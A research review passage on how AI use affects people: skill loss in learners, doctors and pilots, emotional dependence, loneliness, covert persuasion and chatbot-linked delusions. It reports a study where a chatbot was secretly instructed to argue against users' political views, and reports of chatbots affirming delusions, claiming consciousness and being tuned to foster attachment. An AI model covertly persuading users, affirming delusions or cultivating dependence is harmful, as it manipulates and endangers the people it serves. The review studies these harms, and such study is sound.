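Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes the point that someone who practised checking facts with AI may later do worse than someone who practised alone, even though both have improved. Comparing each person only with their own baseline would show both improvements but miss the difference between them.

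Losing an unused skill does harm only if somebody will need it later. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that routine skill loss looks harmless as long as AI is always available and reliable. The harm appears when the AI is unavailable or makes mistakes that only a skilled person would catch.

### Experiments with learners

Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who are still learning. Yao reports that in a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. Another group, who used an AI tutor that gave hints, also got higher practice grades but did not do worse on the exam.

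Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17%, but those figures give 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster either.

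How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Groups that had it write or repair their code averaged 24 to 39% on the quiz, while groups that asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged 65 to 86%. But each of the six patterns Shen and Tamkin describe covers only two to seven people, and participants chose their own way of working. The more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

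Newer tools such as coding agents edit the program themselves, so the user mainly writes requests and reviews the results. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. The agent users' first version was more accurate, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, they did about equally well, because the agent users' better starting code roughly offset their weaker understanding of it.

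Some of this difference lasts beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of the 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 14 of the 29 who used it. By a later test, the number who could recall nothing had risen from 7 to 12 among the AI users and stayed at 1 in the other group. The students without AI spent about 50% longer on the work, so they may have remembered more simply because they had looked at the code for longer.

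AI doesn't always slow learning by a measurable amount. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. During the middle 20 minutes, two groups could use AI to see where one object belonged, for a small penalty that was higher in one group than in the other. Between the first and last unaided rounds, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the higher-penalty group by 1.66 and the lower-penalty group by 1.32. These differences could easily be due to chance. In the last round all three groups were equally accurate, though the lower-penalty group took longer over each puzzle (112 seconds, against 92 for those without AI). All three groups improved, so if AI did any harm here, it was by limiting how much people improved.

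An employer who checks only average performance can also miss opposite effects among workers. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

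### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied skills that most adults already have. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. One group had an AI assistant for the first part of a session of about 15 minutes. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, with the option to skip any of them.

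| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result is probably too large. To screen out people who couldn't do fractions, the team dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment instead screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

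In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well on the pretest, which makes the comparison more credible, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

These experiments can't show whether people became less able to do the work or less willing. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, and in each experiment extra skipping could account for about half of the gap. Someone who has just had a machine do the work may resent having to do it themselves. The test also came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the effect might have been gone by the next morning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how long it lasts or whether it builds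 up with daily use.

### Detection rates before and after AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it in some colonoscopies but not others.

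Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). A drop that large would rarely occur by chance.

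But other things could have changed besides the use of AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether patients were randomly selected for colonoscopy without AI once the clinics had it.

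Men made up 38% of the patients before AI and 45% after. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate slightly. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose an ability in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the picture when AI was marking it. A doctor who got used to waiting for the marks might keep doing so when the AI was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job,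 such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit may be easier to correct than a lost skill.

Budzyń and Romańczyk initially told GI & Hepatology News that the drop, seen in most of the doctors, pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their published reply to critics, they called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. The more cautious description fits the evidence better, because the study had only about 40 colonoscopies per doctor before AI and 34 after, too few to show which individuals had got worse.

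### Newer colonoscopy data

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
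|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After it was removed, their detection rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate. But they did the final colonoscopies about 17 months after the first, and the experience they gained in that time may have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

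The study also does not rule out a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

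Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but the last phase in Norway gave the doctors months of unaided practice. A doctor who did badly in the first ten colonoscopies and then recovered would show almost no change in the average.

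Another three-year study found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that the doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when working without AI, but urges caution because the same doctors worked with and without AI throughout.

### Whether the loss grows and whether it reverses

Researchers can estimate how many decibels of hearing a patient loses with each additional 100 mg/m² of cisplatin. None of the skill studies gives a comparable figure for AI use. The closest is a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), described by Trattner, which covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and in the longer run they scored lower on entrance examinations. But the students chose when to start,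 and some may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) of people who used AI to check claims. Participants' accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell from week to week. The decline is consistent with a growing loss of skill, but without a comparison group, boredom could explain it equally well.

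Several studies found no loss of skill, or even a benefit, when the AI was unavailable. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people make a series of decisions, with no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. In a call centre that Yao describes, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it. They may have learned good answers from the AI, or gained experience in the meantime.

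People can usually regain a lost skill with practice, unlike lost hearing. This weakens the case for early detection, since an organisation could often wait for a problem and then retrain people. Waiting is riskier when the AI might fail suddenly, because a surgeon or pilot can't retrain during the emergency. It is also riskier for children, since Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, after the class has moved on.

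### Whether people notice

People can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. In early 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts on his technology blog. METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

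The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and the real benefit may be much larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were probably the least willing to work without it. According to Dubach, 30 to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

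Tests of unaided skill could have the same problem. If people who rely heavily on AI avoid the tests, the remaining results will look reassuring. Some people may also cheat. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, in the second study despite explicit warnings.

Workers now report larger gains from AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

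The evidence is mixed on whether people notice that they have become less able without AI, which is a separate question from whether they misjudge how much it speeds them up. Bastani's students, surveyed after the exam, did not think that ChatGPT had caused them to learn less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group correctly reported learning less than the control group did. Balepur's agent users also recognised that they understood their code less well, and their ratings were related to their quiz scores. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI.

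So people who build something with AI can often tell that they don't fully understand it. The slow decline of a skill they rarely use is harder to notice, but none of these studies followed anyone long enough to test that. Noticing may not change people's behavior much. The students in Balepur's study still preferred the agent, and one rarely reviewed its code despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

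Managers and teachers are in a worse position because they mostly see finished work. In Balepur's study, the least skilled students submitted code as accurate as that of the most skilled when working with the agent. When Wu's team predicted people's final unaided performance from their middle-round results, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

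### What might change first

A drop in persistence may be an early sign of skill loss, since people who give up quickly get less practice. Liu and colleagues showed that AI can reduce persistence, at least briefly. But they measured skipping and correct answers on the same three problems, so their experiment can't show whether people start giving up before they lose skill.

Another possible measure is how long people work on a problem before asking the AI. Wu's team recorded this for every puzzle and calculated the share of time each person spent working alone. People with a higher share improved more between the first and last rounds, even after the researchers controlled for initial ability. Each additional minute alone, out of the 20 minutes with AI available, was associated with answers that were 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The number of requests for help did not predict improvement,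 so counting how often employees consult an AI might miss changes in their skill.

This is the best evidence so far for an early sign, but it is weak. Plausible values for the strength of the link start just above zero. Adding the time spent alone reduced the error in predicting people's final accuracy by only about 9%. Everything happened within about an hour, and almost everyone improved, so the measure predicted who would learn less rather than who would lose skill. None of these studies has shown that a fall in persistence or in time spent alone predicts a later loss of an established skill.

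Yao's own study shows how such a sign could mislead. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for traces that AI help would probably leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger traces improved their contest ratings slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation. But among programmers who started in the AI era and reached an elite contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better.

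In Yao's explanation, the elite programmers used AI to practise more effectively, while many others used it to avoid practising. The traces may also have nothing to do with AI, since good programmers tend to get problems right at the first attempt. Either way, an alarm based on this pattern would flag some people who are learning quickly.

### Checks on pilots and baggage screeners

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In Europe, they take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, and must show that they can fly by hand after an engine failure. The examiner compares the pilot with a fixed standard, so a pilot who has declined from excellent to adequate still passes.

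More sensitive tests do find differences between working pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly chosen airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The pilots were all in service and had presumably passed their regular checks, much as a patient with damage at 12 kHz can pass an ordinary hearing test. However, the study compared groups at a single time, so it doesn't show that any individual pilot's skill had declined.

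Pilots may lose different skills at different speeds. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks. A test of only their manual control would have missed most of the problem. The equivalent for programmers might be a test that checks whether they can write correct code but not whether they can find a fault in someone else's.

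Regular checks don't always reveal how much skill people have kept. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, lacked an adequate process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automation and fly by hand.

Airports test baggage screeners during their ordinary work. In a method called threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The screener has to report it, and the machine then shows that it was a fake. Screeners can't prepare for a test because they don't know when one is coming, and missing a fake endangers nobody. A similar test for people who review AI output would plant known errors in it and count how many they catch. This would measure how alert reviewers are while working with the AI, but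 not how well they would manage without it.

The fakes may also help screeners stay alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer than that. The fakes make threats seem more common, which probably improves detection, but it also means that a screener's score on them may not match their performance in an airport that uses none. The fakes also come from a library of known threats, so a good score doesn't show that the screener would recognise a new kind of bomb.

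Even with frequent tests, small declines are hard to detect in one person. An airport screener who catches 80 of 100 fake threats could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 71 to 87%. The airport can narrow that range by inserting hundreds more, each of which takes a few seconds to check. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of practice with it switched off. Each test without AI takes a whole colonoscopy, and if AI does help doctors find more adenomas, the patient is more likely to have one missed.

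## Checking for dependence, isolation and changed beliefs in regular users

People who talk to a chatbot every day might not only lose skills but also come to depend on it emotionally, see less of other people, or drift towards its opinions. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that emotional harms can build up over weeks or months even if no single reply is harmful, and that people may not notice because their altered feelings still seem like their own. If so, these harms would resemble drug damage to the ear. The argument is theoretical, but several large experiments now allow a partial check on the same four points as for skill loss: whether the harms grow with exposure, whether they are reversible, whether people notice them, and whether they show early signs.

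### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's friendliness much as a pharmacologist varies a dose. They trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern that can be added to the numbers a language model uses internally to represent text, to produce relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, professing feelings, claiming life experiences and showing interest in the user. Adding the vector makes the model act more like a friend, subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal, and a multiplier sets the strength.

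The team made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with multipliers from −1 (the most distant) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with the multiplier, and the replies stayed coherent. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this scale, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.28.

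In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional subjects or UK politics, with a model that either could or couldn't remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

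The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0) in the main trial, on scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference, in points | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the difference |
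| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 | Measured only at the end |

People found the +0.5 version the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most likely to want AI companionship afterwards. The more intense +1 version put some of them off. A company that made its chatbot less effusive could therefore make users more attached to it, and the typical 2025 model was not far below the intensity at which these effects peaked. Cisplatin is different, because a larger total dose generally does more damage.

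Some effects appeared only after repeated conversations. After a single conversation, the relationship-seeking versions had no clear effect on people's interest in AI companionship (+1.3 points) or their belief in AI consciousness (+0.9 points). At the end of each trial, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds that they did were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

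However, the team did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and the trials differed in timing. People in the main trial took the final survey just after a month of regular conversations, whereas people in the other trial had last talked to the chatbot a month earlier. An effect that appears after one conversation and fades within weeks would produce the same pattern as one that builds up over repeated conversations. A third group, with one conversation shortly before the final survey, would have separated these explanations.

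### Enjoying it less and missing it more

In Kirk's trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed but felt sadder when conversations ended, although these two measures usually rise and fall together. Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and regard wanting something more while enjoying it less as a possible sign of dependence. Kirk's team found this pattern in 23% of participants.

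That figure is less alarming than it sounds. Ratings drift by chance, and if liking and wanting both drifted at random, wanting would rise and liking would fall in about a quarter of people. The average rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the ending more than a gradual build-up.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because chance drift affects every group equally. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11. So the chatbot's behaviour probably caused the pattern in some people.

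On its own, neither enjoying a chatbot less nor wanting it more is a good early sign of dependence. People also enjoy a chatbot less when they are getting bored with it and will soon stop using it. Wanting it more may just mean that a person has found it useful or pleasant, and in 45% of participants liking and wanting rose together. Falling enjoyment combined with rising wanting is a better candidate, but nobody has shown that it predicts harm. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably changed people's emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). To find out whether the combination is a warning sign, researchers would need to track people with this pattern for much longer than four weeks and see whether they lose more sleep, friends or work than others do.

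The subject of the conversations had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group seemed to have improved while the emotional group had stayed the same. Discussing feelings with the chatbot may therefore have been less helpful than discussing politics, but not harmful, though the comparison with the one-conversation group was not randomised either.

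### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran an earlier trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Those who used the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it.

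Fang's team randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but people decided for themselves how long to talk. The team adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month went badly, perhaps because a relationship ended, might talk longer and also end up lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, and so did time with other people, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and the team acknowledges that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

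In the randomized comparisons, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed for the same amount of use, but these advantages faded among heavier users. Personal conversations also led to less dependence than open-ended ones. In Kirk's trial, by contrast, emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot more than political ones did. The comparison groups differ, so both results could be right, but it would be premature to treat personal conversation as a danger sign.

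Nobody can measure a person's dependence on a chatbot before they have used it, so Fang's team took its baseline measurement after a week, when the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Any dependence that formed in the first few days would already be in that baseline, much as a late first hearing test may include damage from the drug. For people who have used chatbots for years, a true baseline is no longer available.

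Averages can also hide the people most at risk. For a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Signs of dependence were more common among the heaviest users, and a test given to a random sample of users would include few of these heavy users.

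Studies that follow people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who began using chatbots more for company later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict later connection. Lonely people do seem to turn to chatbots, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users will exaggerate the harm. Whether chatbots also make people lonelier is less certain.

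In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed closely involved with the characters had lower well-being, which the team linked mainly to spending less time with others in person. But nearly two thirds of the users had dropped out, and a person who loses friends for other reasons may both feel worse and keep talking to a character. A Stanford HAI report, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), describes lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions, but here too a loss of friends could explain both the lower well-being and the use of companions.

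Chatbots can make people feel less lonely in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment completed by 922 people, some of whom talked to an AI companion each day while the others only reported how lonely they were. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites evidence that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a study in which daily texting with another person worked better than texting with an AI, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot has less reason to call a friend, so they could slowly lose human contact even if each conversation brings relief. A test taken straight after a conversation could miss this harm.

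### Two weeks without AI

To get around the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots, researchers can take AI away from regular users at random, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the team checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

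| Effect of 14 days without AI, compared with one day | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Interactions in person | +0.18 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban ended | −0.16 |

The effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The team found no clear change in mood, general well-being or time spent working. Some people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, for instance with a recipe. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce contact with other people even when it is used only for practical tasks.

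The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14, and people who expect a break from technology to improve their social lives may report that it did. The 14-day group received up to $80 for staying away from AI and the one-day group about $6, which may explain why 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. The result was similar when the researchers adjusted for the difference in completion rates.

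People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, as one would expect if the effect on loneliness builds up over months or years. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. If each extra minute a day made people lonelier, heavier daily users should also have benefited more than lighter ones, but they didn't. That result fits better with lonely people choosing to use chatbots more, although people's estimates of their own use are imprecise.

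Unlike hearing loss from cisplatin, loneliness in this experiment eased within two weeks. So any loneliness that AI causes in typical users is at least partly reversible, which weakens the case for early detection. A lonely user could try using AI less and see whether it helps.

The improvement outlasted the ban, but this doesn't show that people could return to their old habits without harm. Two weeks after the ban ended, the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the other group, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had changed. No one knew how lonely these people had been before they first used AI, so the recovery may also have been incomplete.

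The study probably also missed the people most dependent on AI, since all its participants had agreed to give AI up for $40 a week. Some consequences also last longer than the feeling. For example, a friendship that ended from neglect may not resume just because someone stops using a chatbot.

A drop in time spent with other people might be an early sign of loneliness. In Zhao's experiment, people who were socialising more after one week tended to be less lonely after two, and this accounted for a small part of the benefit. If the same order holds when people start using AI, a fall in contact would come before a rise in loneliness. The analysis was exploratory and covered only people giving up AI, so this still needs to be tested in people who are starting.

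A loneliness questionnaire would rarely detect an effect of this size in one person. Suppose the questionnaire is fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.8 between two tests of people who haven't changed. A person's score would then have to worsen by about one standard deviation to stand out from ordinary variation at a 5% false alarm rate, according to the formula used for hearing tests. That is ten times the average effect Zhao's team found during the ban. A few people may have changed that much, but for most users, any harm could be detected only by comparing large groups.

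### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot might also change people's opinions gradually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, with web search and other features of commercial products, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

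Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the team estimated that the covert arguments shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and that the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. In weekly surveys, the team detected no effect from the covert persuasion in any week and no sign that its effect was growing.

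Part of the gap arises because the researchers surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, before its effect had time to fade. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot's arguments about social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert one.

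The covert arguments were also rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. If the covert arguments had the same effect on everyone who received them, it would still be only about 0.07 standard deviations.

Repeated arguments showed little sign of having a cumulative effect. The team used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (1.9 against 0.8 on average) but were no more persuaded. The effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours (0.10) than among those with one in the past week (0.06). These groups may have differed in other ways, but the effect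 seems more likely to fade than to build up.

This is good evidence that slow exposure need not add up to a large change. It doesn't rule out accumulation from heavier exposure, since even the top third had only about two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. Every weekday for a month, Kirk's participants talked to a chatbot that acted as if it had feelings, and their beliefs about AI consciousness shifted. But the team measured those beliefs only at the end, so nobody knows whether the shift grew week by week.

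Testing individual users would be a poor way to look for covert persuasion. The average shift on basic income was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, far less than one person's answers vary from week to week. People also change their political opinions for many legitimate reasons. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so some users did notice something. Velez and colleagues suggest checking what the chatbot writes, because the persuasion has to appear there.

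### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Since 2025 there have been many reports of chatbots endorsing delusions or adding to them, for example by agreeing that a user has made a revolutionary discovery or has awakened a conscious machine.

Such cases appear rarely in medical records. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 (about 0.07%) whom a chatbot might have harmed, PsyPost reports.

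Both figures are probably too low. As *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* explains, the Vanderbilt team searched for words such as "ChatGPT", so it could find a case only if a clinician had asked about AI and written down the answer. Both searches also missed people who never sought treatment.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of all its users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm, because some of these people would have been ill anyway. There is no reliable estimate of how many people develop delusions because of a chatbot.

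*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports sent to a support group, about half by the affected people and half by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. In reports that gave durations, the person had typically used chatbots for about a year and had symptoms for four months. Isolation appeared in 57% of reports, lost sleep in 16% and compulsive use in 13%.

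These are plausible warning signs, but the reports can't show whether they came before the delusions. The form for relatives had a single question about when the harm happened, with no separate dates for lost sleep, withdrawal and the first strange belief. The reports also came only from people who believed a chatbot had done harm. Many users may lose sleep over a chatbot without ever becoming deluded, and a warning sign is useful only if it is much rarer in those users than in the ones who do become deluded.

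*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 dated messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious, they lasted more than 50% longer. Software that scans conversations could look for such messages. However, the team had no comparable logs from unharmed users, so it could not estimate a false alarm rate. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share borderline cases, in which use looked worrying but no harm followed. These would help researchers estimate that rate.

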